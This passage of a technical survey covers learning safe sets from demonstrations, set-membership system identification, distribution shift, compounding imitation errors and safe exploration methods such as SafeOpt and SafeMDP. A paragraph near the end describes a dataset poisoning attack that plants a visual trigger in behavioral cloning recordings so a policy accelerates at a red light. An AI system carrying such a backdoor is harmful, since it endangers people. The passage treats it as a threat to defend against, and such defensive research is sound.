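This guarantee covers new policies similar to the demonstrators' policies, so the learner may still reject other kinds of safe policies. If drivers' top speeds are uniformly distributed between 0 and a cap of 30 m/s, the gap between the fastest of $n$ demonstrations and the cap averages $30/(n+1)$ m/s. If every driver stays at least 3 m/s below the cap, the gap is always at least 3 m/s, however many demonstrations there are. The learner will soon accept nearly all similarly cautious drivers, but it will never learn that 29 m/s is safe.

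Convex sets in general are also intersection-closed, but their VC dimension is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee for them. No other bound can hold for every distribution either. If the learner sees 1,000 draws from a million equally likely points on a circle in feature space, the hull of those draws contains none of the other points, because no point on a circle is a weighted average of others. The learner will therefore refuse at least 99.9% of new demonstrators. It has no safe alternative, since the true safe set might be the hull of any subset of the million points that includes the ones it has seen.

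The faster rates for random polytopes avoid this problem by assuming that the points don't concentrate near the boundary, which holds for a uniform distribution. *Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes with general densities* assumes a bounded density and remarks that this assumption seems unavoidable, because without it a distribution could put most of its probability on many points near the boundary.

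The closure algorithm's bound does not apply to intersections of half-spaces, even when the number of half-space constraints is limited. *PAC Learning with Improvements* lists these intersections as an example of an intersection-closed family. If the number of half-spaces is unlimited, the VC dimension is infinite. If it is limited to ten, say, the VC dimension is finite but the family is no longer intersection-closed, because two ten-sided polygons can overlap in a polygon with up to 20 sides.

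### Learning how the system moves

Finding a policy in the hull, like building a safety filter or barrier function, requires a model of how the system responds to actions, often with a bound on the model's error. Set-membership estimation can provide this bound, and under certain conditions it needs little data.

The earlier resistor example shows why. At a current of 1 ampere, each voltage reading equals the resistance plus an error of at most 0.5 in either direction. The resistances consistent with all the readings run from the highest reading minus 0.5 to the lowest reading plus 0.5. A value that is too high by $a$ remains consistent only if no error falls within $a$ of the lower limit, $-0.5$. If the errors are uniform, this has probability $(1-a)^n$ after $n$ readings, which is small once $a$ is much larger than $1/n$.

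After $n$ readings, the range of consistent values is on average $2/(n+1)$ ohms wide. After 100 readings, it is about 0.02 ohms wide, while the usual 95% confidence interval around the mean is 0.11 ohms wide. After 10,000 readings, the widths are 0.0002 and 0.011 ohms.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, proved the first such rate for a system that moves, where each state depends on earlier errors. The system is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$ with unknown matrices $A$ and $B$, and each component of the error $w_t$ has the same known limit. With $n_x$ state variables and $n_u$ control inputs, the diameter of the consistent set after $T$ steps is at most of order

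$$\frac{n_x^{1.5}(n_x+n_u)^2}{T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The error of ordinary least squares falls only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The dependence on the number of variables looks poor, but in simulations the set-membership method scaled about as well as least squares. On a linear model of a Boeing 747 in flight, its sets were smaller than the 90% confidence regions from least squares.

The proof divides the recording into blocks. In each block, the states and controls must vary enough for every wrong candidate to predict something noticeably different from the truth. If the error comes close to the right limit when a candidate's prediction differs in this way, that candidate is no longer consistent with the recording. Small random changes to the controls can provide the variation, but a learner that only has old recordings cannot add them. For example, it can learn little about hard braking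 if the driver never braked hard.

The rate also requires a tight error limit, meaning one that the errors come arbitrarily close to. If the engineer with the resistor allows for errors of 0.6 volts when the actual errors never exceed 0.5, the range of consistent values stays at least 0.2 ohms wide. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the set shrinks to a neighbourhood whose size is proportional to the excess in the error limit.

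Estimating the error limit from the data is risky. The smallest limit that fits the resistor readings is half the difference between the highest and lowest readings. It is never larger than the true limit, and using it leaves only one resistance consistent with the readings, which is almost certainly wrong. Li and colleagues therefore add a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. This preserves the $1/T$ rate, but choosing the margin still requires knowing or assuming how often errors come close to the limit.

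Zeng, Yu and Ozay (2025), in *System Identification Under Bounded Noise*, prove that no method's estimation error can in general shrink faster than $1/T$ for stable linear systems whose errors are not concentrated near their limits. With uniform errors, for example, estimating the system to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes at least about 50 steps. They also prove that least squares cannot improve on $1/\sqrt{T}$ even when the errors are bounded. In their simulations, moving the least-squares estimate to the nearest point of the consistent set kept the low error of least squares on short recordings and achieved the faster rate on long ones. A conservative learner should still plan for the whole set, since any single estimate in it may be wrong.

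Different components of the error often have different limits. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the analysis to errors confined to any convex set. If the set has flat faces and the errors are uniform, the rate is still $1/T$. If the set is a ball in $n$ dimensions, the guaranteed rate is only $T^{-2/(n+1)}$, the same exponent as for random hulls in rounded sets. The rates differ because a slice of small thickness $h$ has volume proportional to $h$ at a flat face but only of order $h^{(n+1)/2}$ at the edge of a ball, so random points rarely fall there. For a ball, the guaranteed rate is no better than that of least squares with three state variables and worse with more, although the actual sets may shrink faster than the bound.

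Similar rates hold for some nonlinear systems. Yi, Lu and Yu (2026), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises*, study systems in which the controls multiply the state. With $n$ state variables and $m$ controls, their bound on the number of steps needed to reduce the diameter of the consistent set to $\epsilon$ is of order $n^{3.5}m^5/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of controls multiplies this bound by 32.

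*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo et al., 2026) proves the $1/T$ rate for systems built from known analytic functions with unknown weights. Analytic functions, such as polynomials, sines and exponentials, equal a power series around every point. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can't be zero over a whole region, so random controls eventually reveal the effect of each weight.

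Without this property, even unlimited data may not be enough. Musavi and colleagues give the example

$$x_{t+1}=a\,f(x_t-4)+b\,u_t+w_t,$$

where $a=b=1$ but the learner knows neither. The known function $f$ equals $\exp(-1/x^2)$ when $x$ is positive and vanishes everywhere else. The controls are random numbers between −2 and 2, and the errors are between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, the state can never exceed 3, so the term with $a$ is always zero. The learner can estimate $b$ as precisely as it likes but learns nothing about $a$. Least squares simply keeps its initial guess for $a$, which may be badly wrong. The consistent set still includes every value of $a$, so a controller that plans for the whole set will treat states above 4 as unpredictable.

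## Changed conditions and unsafe demonstrations

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which demonstrations were recorded and those in which the learner acts. For example, a car might learn from demonstrations recorded in a quiet suburb in summer and then drive through a city centre in winter. The effect on safety depends on what has changed and on how the learner built its safe set.

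| What changes | Hull of feature expectations | Region of recorded states | Likelihood limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| How the world responds to actions | Holds, if the learner uses the policy's features in the new world | Can fail | Can fail |
| New kinds of state appear | Holds, if costs are still the same weighted sums of features | Does not cover them | Can fail |
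| The rules become stricter | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| The rules depend on something unrecorded | Can fail | Can fail | Holds, unless the demonstrators reacted to it |

A new goal doesn't affect the safety guarantees, because their proofs don't use the reward, but changed dynamics can break them. The likelihood bound relies on the environment's probabilities cancelling, and they don't cancel if the demonstrations were recorded on dry roads and the learner drives on ice. If a skid happens on one dry trip in 10,000 and one icy trip in 100, a learner that copies the demonstrator perfectly is 100 times as likely to skid on ice as the demonstrator was on dry roads. A set of recorded states can fail too, since braking that stopped the car at the line on a dry road may take it past the line on ice.

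No method can infer a stricter rule from demonstrations that predate it. Suppose a town cuts the permitted share of speeding, $x_1$, from 0.35 to 0.2. The hull of three earlier drivers at (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) still includes (0.3, 0.1), which now breaks the rule. Someone who knows about the change can add $x_1\le 0.2$ to the inferred constraints, which keeps 75% of the hull's area. Deleting the driver at (0.3, 0.1) would also be safe, but would leave only a line segment. If the rules become looser, the old hull is still conservative.

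### Carrying the hull into a new environment

The hull can remain valid under new dynamics because it limits what a policy's features add up to, however the policy produces them. Suppose the cost functions, thresholds, features and discount factor stay the same. Write $\mathbf{f}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathbf{f}_{\text{new}}$ for feature expectations in the two environments, and $J^{\text{old}}_j$ and $J^{\text{new}}_j$ for expected costs. If $\mathbf{f}_{\text{new}}(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{old}}(\pi_i)$ for some weights that are not negative and sum to one, then

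$$J^{\text{new}}_j(\pi)=\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}_{\text{new}}(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}_{\text{old}}(\pi_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i J^{\text{old}}_j(\pi_i)\le\xi_j.$$

So a policy is safe in the new environment if its features there lie in the old hull.

The demonstrators' own policies may not stay safe when conditions change. If the driver at (0.3, 0.1) moves to a city where other cars keep cutting in, the same habits might produce (0.3, 0.4), which exceeds the closeness limit of 0.35. The hull excludes that point, so the learner has to drive differently.

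Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with an idealised imitator that stored the demonstrators' exact policies and chose the best one for each task. In the grid worlds, the two performed identically when the dynamics stayed the same. The imitator became unsafe when the demonstrations came from a grid where 20% of actions were random and the test grid had no randomness. It also became unsafe at the junction when aggressive drivers replaced defensive ones. CoCoRL's policies remained safe in both tests.

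The difficulty is in finding $\mathbf{f}_{\text{new}}(\pi)$, because the old recordings contain no information about how the new environment responds. The learner needs a model, and small errors in the model add up. Suppose that in every state the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most one percentage point. A simulated car and a real one can then stay together with a probability of at least 0.99 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, a feature between 0 and 1 has a discounted total between 0 and 10, and the model's estimate of it can be wrong by up to

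$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.9^t\,(1-0.99^t)\approx 0.83.$$

That is about 8% of the range. The learner must move the hull's facets inwards to allow for it, and the three drivers' triangle vanishes once the allowance exceeds 5%. If the learner knows that both features are costs, it can still permit policies with $x_1\le 0.22$, $x_2\le 0.22$ and $x_1+x_2\le 0.24$.

Trial runs avoid the need for a model, but the learner then has to run a policy before knowing whether it is safe.

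Even with a perfect model, the hull may contain no policy that is achievable in the new environment. If dense traffic forces every driver to spend at least 32% of the time too close to another car, some policies still meet the real limit of 35%, but none meets the hull's limit of 30%. Unless the learner knows that closeness is a cost, the plain hull also rejects every policy on an empty road, because the triangle only includes policies that are too close to other cars at least 10% of the time. When the hull contains no achievable policy, the learner has to use a fallback, which may not transfer either, since standing still is safe before a junction but dangerous on a motorway.

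### Features that miss what matters

The transfer proof requires the features to determine the costs. If they do so only approximately, the guarantee weakens by an amount we can calculate. Suppose each true cost differs from a weighted sum of the features by at most $\eta$ at every step. Over a whole run the difference is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. This error can occur once in judging the demonstrations and once in judging the learner's policy, so

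$$J_j(\pi)\le\xi_j+\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.01$, the excess is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. But suppose driving fast has a cost of 1 beside a school and 0 elsewhere, and the features omit schools. The best single estimate of the cost is then ½, which is off by ½ in both places. So $\eta=½$, and the bound rises to 10, the top of the scale, where it no longer limits the excess.

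The same problem arises when a neural network learns the features from camera images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter that works on a compressed representation can distinguish only what the encoder has kept. Sometimes the camera never captured the relevant detail. A hot pan and a cold one can look the same in a colour photograph, and a model cannot learn to tell them apart from such photographs, however long it trains. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies such hazards by comparing models trained on colour images alone with models that also receive infrared or touch data.

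### Compounding errors

An imitator can cause distribution shift even if nothing in the world has changed. A small steering error takes a car to a position the demonstrator never occupied, where the imitator has no examples to copy and is more likely to err again.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an imitator chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each of $T$ steps is at most 1. The probability of any mistake during the run is at most $T\epsilon$, and a mistake can add up to $T$ to the total loss, so the expected extra loss is at most $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, this bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

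*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem by Kääriäinen as an example where the worst case occurs and expected mistakes grow quadratically with sequence length. Each error makes the following outputs wrong until another error reverses it. Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes for the same 100 steps and error rate.

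Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data in the states that the imitator reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on all the data and repeat.

Suppose a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it visits then has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u=5$, the example gives 0.5 instead of 10. For a mistake that nobody can correct, such as driving off a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the improvement disappears. DAgger also must run imperfect policies to collect its data, which is dangerous outside a simulator unless someone can intervene.

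Later work showed that plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the imitator gives to each recorded action. Added over a recording, these losses measure how well the imitator predicts the whole sequence of actions. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies that use the same parameters at every step. With $n$ recordings and a total cost of at most $R$, the extra cost is then at most of order

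$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

If the only cost is 1 for a crash at any point in the trip, $R=1$ and the bound on the added crash probability does not depend on the trip's length. If each step can cost up to 1, $R$ equals the number of steps and the bound grows linearly with that number. The bound grows quadratically again if a separate policy is learned for each time step. Foster and colleagues found that loss did not increase with task length in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, when they scaled the reward to keep its total range fixed.

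This analysis suits discrete choices, such as turning left or right, which an imitator can copy exactly. An imitator can only approximate a continuous action, such as a steering angle, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting errors can grow exponentially. An error that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. Exponential growth can occur even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves.

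The proof uses two systems and two experts, where each expert stabilises one system but would destabilise the other. The recordings are not enough to determine which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would imitate the expert poorly. A smooth, deterministic imitator that copies the expert well will therefore destabilise one of the two systems.

More complicated policies or better data can avoid this result. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two common practices in robotics. The first, for stable systems, is to have the imitator carry out a planned sequence of actions without reacting to each new state, so that its reactions cannot amplify small errors. The second, for systems that are stable only under the expert's control, is to add random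 noise to some of the expert's actions while recording. The expert then has to correct the deviations, and the imitator learns the corrections. Without such a change to the data, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

Noise is also useful to a conservative learner, but only if the noisy demonstrations are still safe. A driver can swerve a little and recover on a wide, empty track, but not when passing 20 cm from a wall.

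### Stopping when the demonstrations no longer decide

A learner might also give up control when it no longer knows what the expert would do. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) develops a method for this that works under any change of dynamics. For deterministic policies, the method starts with a finite class of policies that includes the expert's and keeps every policy that matches all the recorded actions.

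A pure set-membership learner would follow one policy consistent with the demonstrations and stop as soon as any other consistent policy disagreed with it. Since the expert's policy is among them, every action taken before stopping would match the expert's. But the learner might stop almost immediately, because some consistent policy will usually disagree. The method of Goel and colleagues instead compares the learner with a small set of policies, called validators. It selects them using recordings of the expert in the new environment that show only the states, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands. On most of these recordings, the validators should disagree with the learner before its actions differ from the expert's.

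With high probability, the resulting learner rarely stops in the original environment, and its cost before stopping in the new one is only slightly higher than the expert's. However, with a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the explicit bound requires about 2.1 million recordings from each environment to limit both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the maximum total cost, to 10%. Far fewer recordings may actually be needed.

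The guarantee does not cover what happens after the learner stops. A car that gives up control in the middle of a junction is in danger, but the guarantee excludes its costs from that moment. The method also needs an expert who has already driven in the new environment.

### Staying in familiar states

Barrier functions can be used to intervene before the system reaches unfamiliar states. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains one from camera images of safe demonstrations alone. Like LS3, the method works in a latent space, and a network learns how actions move the system through it. Like the method of Robey and colleagues, it needs artificial unsafe points. It creates them by finding actions that the demonstrators would have been unlikely to take and predicting where each would lead one step later. It then trains the barrier function to be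 negative at those points and uses it as a safety filter.

They tested the filter on a robot crossing a room with an obstacle and on a car in a square corridor. The controllers it corrected did not account for safety, as one headed straight for its goal and the other always drove forwards. The table shows the percentage of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room. The intervention score, in brackets, measures how much the filter changed the controllers' actions.

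| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% (0) | 81.0% (0) |
| Barrier function | 0.3% (109) | 1.6% (278) |
| Reject actions unlikely under the demonstrators, strictest setting | 2.5% (189) | 8.8% (751) |
| Reject actions whose outcome several models disagree about, best setting | 42.9% (53) | 78.6% (43) |

The barrier function did better than the second method while intervening much less, probably because it accounts for where the system is heading and not just whether the next action is unusual. However, the comparison somewhat favours the barrier function because, under either of the other methods, the system carried out the original action unfiltered if none of 200 sampled actions passed the test, whereas a conservative filter would have stopped the system.

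Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to keep the system in familiar states, because training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points. The demonstrations also have to exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable. For the car, a person had to drive carefully enough to avoid such states.

A learned model can also be confidently wrong about the states it predicts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that never entered a certain forbidden region during training. The paper's world model, a network that predicts future observations, predicted that if the car drove into the region, it would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

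UNISafe trains several networks to predict each next state and measures how much their predictions disagree. It subtracts the randomness that each network predicts, since outcomes can be random even in situations the training data covers well. Any step where the remaining disagreement exceeds a threshold counts as a failure, like a collision. UNISafe then learns, inside the world model, from which states the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure and which actions avoid them.

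UNISafe sets the threshold using conformal prediction, which ranks new cases against held-out examples. For instance, the learner can compute a disagreement score for each of 99 held-out familiar trajectories and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new trajectory from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of a higher score. This limits false alarms but not the chance of missing a real danger, since the networks may all agree on the same wrong prediction.

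In one test, UNISafe learned from 1,000 safe trajectories of a simulated car that never entered the forbidden region. It correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 reduced its accuracy on unsafe states to 43%.

In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The unfiltered policy failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. A filter that ignored uncertainty reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%, with another 8% of trials unfinished. Both filters had learned from successes and failures. A version trained only on successful demonstrations failed in 28% of trials, which suggests that detecting unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for learning from examples of failure when the task is complicated.

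UNISafe fixes its threshold in advance, but the filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how conservative it is while the robot is running. The filter compares each predicted state with the one inferred from the next observation, uses the errors to build a set of plausible states, and evaluates an action by the least safe of them. This resembles a set-membership method, but the set can widen only after the model has made a bad prediction, which may be too late if the first bad prediction results in a collision.

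### One unsafe demonstration

So far all the demonstrations have been safe. Suppose a fourth driver, who speeds for 90% of the drive, joins the three in the earlier example. With this driver's point, (0.9, 0.1), the hull also includes (0.5, 0.1), which is halfway to the driver at (0.1, 0.1) and well over the limit of 0.35. The hull becomes four times as large, and 47% of it exceeds the limit.

One bad point can stretch the convex hull as far as the feature's range allows, and without limit if the feature has no maximum. Statisticians measure this sensitivity by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that must move to infinity for the estimate to go there too. *Algorithmic and geometric aspects of data depth with focus on β-skeleton depth* (2019) gives it as $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ numbers and ½ for the median. *Illumination depth* (2019) notes that a single added observation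 can dislocate the convex hull, so the hull is as fragile as the mean.

Small violations in the demonstrations can lead to only small violations by the learner. If demonstrator $i$ exceeds a limit by $v_i$, the safety proof shows that a policy with weights $\lambda_i$ exceeds it by at most $\sum_i\lambda_i v_i$. A driver who speeds 36% of the time can therefore lead the learner over the limit by at most one percentage point. But the learner chooses the weights, and if speeding saves time, it will put as much weight as possible on the demonstrator who speeds the most.

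One remedy is to cap the weights. If no demonstrator can have a weight above 0.02, three bad drivers who each exceed the limit by at most 0.65 can push the learner over it by at most 3 × 0.02 × 0.65, or about 0.04. The cap also forces every policy to match an average of at least 50 demonstrators, so the learner loses most of the unusual but safe behaviour that made the hull useful.

Other methods differ in how badly one unsafe demonstration affects them. A likelihood limit can multiply the share of bad behaviour in the recordings by at most $1/q$. A set-membership learner can rule out the true constraint. If the real speed cap is 20 m/s and one driver reached 25 m/s, only caps of 25 m/s or more fit the recordings. The learner can detect this error only if other evidence contradicts it, for example if a driver in a hurry stayed at 19 m/s. No cap fits both drivers, but the contradiction does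 not show which driver broke the rule.

### Trimming the hull

A better remedy uses halfspace depth, which measures how central a point is among the data. *Statistical depth meets computational geometry* (2015) defines it as the smallest number of data points on one side of any hyperplane through the point, counting those on the hyperplane. A point outside the hull has depth 0, and a corner that only one demonstration occupies has depth 1.

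If at most $m$ demonstrations are unsafe, every policy whose features have a depth of at least $m+1$ is safe. To see why, suppose such a policy, with features $x$, broke a limit $\phi^{\top}x\le\xi$. The points $y$ with $\phi^{\top}y\ge\phi^{\top}x$ form a half-space with $x$ on its edge, so at least $m+1$ demonstrations lie in it. All of them would break the limit too, which contradicts the assumption that at most $m$ are unsafe.

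A set-membership method would also give this region, which is the intersection of the hulls of all groups of $n-m$ demonstrations, because any of these groups might be the safe one. No larger set is guaranteed safe unless the learner knows more about the constraints or about which demonstrations to trust.

Allowing for unsafe demonstrations can leave the learner with far fewer policies to choose from. With the four drivers above and $m=1$, the only point left is (0.3, 0.1), which is safe but gives the learner no choice. With $n$ demonstrations and $d$ features, some point always has a depth of at least $n/(d+1)$. So with 100 demonstrations, the region is guaranteed to be nonempty when allowing for up to 19 unsafe ones if there are four features, but only up to 4 if there are 20 features. In the earlier example of 1,000 optimal demonstrators in a 20-dimensional ball, every demonstration is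 a corner, so allowing for even one unsafe demonstration would make the learner refuse all 1,000 demonstrated policies.

If $m+1$ demonstrators reach exactly the same corner, that corner has a depth of at least $m+1$ and stays in the region. A rare but safe manoeuvre that only one person demonstrated is excluded, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from a violation.

Trimming leads to fewer refusals of safe policies when the constraints are known to be separate caps. If at most $m$ demonstrations are unsafe, the learner can set each cap at the $(m+1)$-th highest demonstrated value, because at least one safe demonstrator reached that value or higher. By the leave-one-out argument, the learner refuses a new safe policy from the same source as the demonstrations with probability at most $d(m+1)/(n+1)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of demonstrations. With 20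 features and 1,000 demonstrations, allowing for five unsafe ones raises this bound from 2% to 12%.

A cruder method is hull peeling, which removes every corner of the hull and repeats until a chosen share of the data remains. *A Note on Experiments and Software For Multidimensional Order Statistics* (2017) implements it with Quickhull. In the earlier cube example, the first round would discard about 125 of the 10,000 points, even if only one was bad. Computing regions of a given depth is harder, and *Illumination depth* identifies it as the bottleneck, especially in higher dimensions.

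All these methods need a limit on the number of unsafe demonstrations, which they cannot infer from the demonstrations alone. If 30 of 100 drivers speed 40% of the time, those 30 may be the fastest of the safe drivers, or they may all be breaking the rule. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) likewise allows a fixed fraction of the data to be arbitrarily corrupt. Imitation mainly requires recovering what most demonstrators do, but the usefulness of a safe set depends on its extremes, where safe and unsafe demonstrations are hardest to tell apart.

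### Mistakes at every step and planted recordings

Choosing which recordings to trust does not help much when nearly all of them contain some errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) studies an expert who takes a wrong action with a small probability $\eta$ at each step. If $\eta=0.05$, only 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no mistake. The paper proves that a learner with only recordings may need a number of them that grows as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$ to match the expert's intended behaviour over $H$ steps. At the same error rate, this factor is about 170 for 100 steps and about 28,500 for 200 steps.

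If a learner can run its own policy and ask the same fallible expert about the states it reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with $H$. Occasional mistakes matter less for the hull, because a demonstrator's features are still a valid safe point as long as the demonstrator's expected costs, including the mistakes, are within the limits.

An attacker can place unsafe demonstrations where they do the most harm. The depth guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on where the bad points are, but $m$ must be at least the number of points the attacker could submit. A contributor with 50 recordings can plant 50 bad points, so the learner should limit how many recordings it accepts from each person or merge each person's recordings into one.

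Trimming cannot detect every attack. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studies altered recordings in which the demonstrated actions are still correct. An imitator trained on them behaves normally until a particular visual pattern appears, then takes an action the attacker chose, such as accelerating at a red light. The feature expectations of these recordings can be ordinary. A safety filter that predicts the consequences of each action could still block the acceleration, unless it learned to recognise danger from the same altered images.

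## Learning beyond the demonstrated set

A learner that stays inside its inferred safe set gathers no evidence about what lies outside it. Suppose it follows a policy at (0.2, 0.2), in the triangle formed by the drivers at (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), and the trip goes well. Adding this point to the demonstrations leaves the hull unchanged, because the point is already a weighted average of the other three. Any set-membership learner has this problem, because it does only what every constraint consistent with the demonstrations permits, so a safe outcome rules out none of those constraints.

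Measuring how costly a safe action was, and not just that it was safe, can tell the learner much more. Suppose the learner knows that some cost, a weighted sum $\phi_1x_1+\phi_2x_2$ of the two features, must not exceed 0.35. If someone measures this cost as 0.1 for the first driver and 0.3 for the second, then

$$0.1\,\phi_1+0.3\,\phi_2=0.1,\qquad 0.3\,\phi_1+0.1\,\phi_2=0.3.$$

The only solution is $\phi_1=1$, $\phi_2=0$, so the rule is $x_1\le 0.35$. Two measurements locate the boundary exactly, which no number of demonstrations labelled only "safe" could do. Most methods for expanding a safe set rely on such measurements and on an assumption about how the measured quantity behaves at points the learner has not tried.

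### Searching without leaving the set

A learner can leave the feasible set while searching for the best policy inside it, even when the set is known. Primal-dual methods, a common way to solve CMDPs, penalise constraint violations. They raise the penalty while the policy breaks the constraint and lower it while the policy complies, so the policy tends to cross the boundary repeatedly before it settles. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a learner without one commits them in the real environment.

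Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that the learner runs to be safe, including the slightly altered ones it tries in order to find out which changes help. Their learner starts from a policy known to satisfy every constraint with some margin, and maximises

$$\text{return}+\eta\sum_i\log(\text{margin}_i).$$

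The logarithm falls steeply as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. The learner also limits each step so no margin shrinks by more than half. A margin of 0.26 is at least 0.13 after one step and 0.065 after two.

In a small simulated problem, 67% to 69% of the policies that a primal-dual method ran broke a constraint, by at most 6% of the required total. The barrier method broke none, but its final policy earned less reward. Chen and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they trained a small part of a language model on simulated human judgements. The barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without a violation, while the primal-dual method reached 2.94 but broke the harmlessness limit in 43.5% of its iterations. The primal-dual policies that met the limit averaged 2.86, so much of the difference seems to come from the barrier method's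 small, cautious steps and not from the limit itself.

A learner could use this approach inside a convex hull, with the facets as constraints. It could start from an equal mixture of the three drivers, at about (0.167, 0.167), which leaves a margin of 0.067 on all three sides of the triangle. It could not start from a single demonstrator at a corner, or from any point in a flat hull, because the margin there is zero.

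### Smoothness

To certify something new, the learner has to assume that similar actions are similarly safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the task hopeless without assumptions. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, chooses among settings, such as patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. A measurable quantity $f(x)$ must stay at or above a threshold $h$, and the learner also tries to make it as large as possible. It starts with at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance. If $\ell(x')$ is a lower confidence bound on $f$ at a setting already known to be safe, a new setting $x$ is safe when

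$$\ell(x')-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two settings.

Suppose the measured margin $\ell(x')-h$ is 0.6 and $L=2$. The margin can't reach zero within a distance of 0.6/2 = 0.3, so every setting within that radius is safe. If the margin falls by only 1 per unit of distance, the learner will measure a margin of 0.3 at the edge of that radius, which certifies another 0.15 of distance. It continues to 0.45, 0.525 and so on, and each measurement halves the remaining distance to the true limit at 0.6. If the confidence bound is always 0.05 below the true value, the learner stops short at 0.55.

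A demonstration alone does not certify any radius, because it shows only that the margin is not negative. The learner first has to repeat the demonstrated behaviour and measure the margin.

The guarantee also depends on $L$ being large enough. If $f$ falls by 3 per unit instead of the assumed 2, a setting at distance 0.3 is already 0.3 below the threshold, but the learner will classify it as safe and try it. Measurements at safe settings may not reveal the error, because the steep part can begin just beyond the last one. An $L$ that is too large is much less dangerous, since it only slows the learner down or, if the available settings are far apart, stops it from expanding.

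SafeOpt gets its confidence bounds from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that it updates after each measurement. It then considers the settings that might be the best and those that might certify new settings as safe, and measures the one whose value is most uncertain. With high probability, it finds nearly the best setting it can reach through safe ones. If the safe settings run from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 2, and the best is at 1.5, a learner that starts at 0 will never find it because it can't cross the unsafe gap.

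### A way back

A vehicle also has to be able to leave the places it explores. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to systems that move from state to state. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a new state only if the state passes the smoothness test and the learner can both reach it and return through certified states. Checking these routes requires knowing where each action leads.

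They tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover with real elevation data from a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the limit at 25. The area included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. When the rover was not required to have a way back, it soon got stuck, even though each move was within the slope limit. Another version always measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not the result could open up new ground. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

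The proof doesn't cover this experiment. The rover's confidence intervals extended about 1.4 standard deviations in each direction, much less than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues chose these narrower intervals because a guarantee over many steps makes the learner very cautious. They also tuned the Gaussian process to the terrain.

### Linearity

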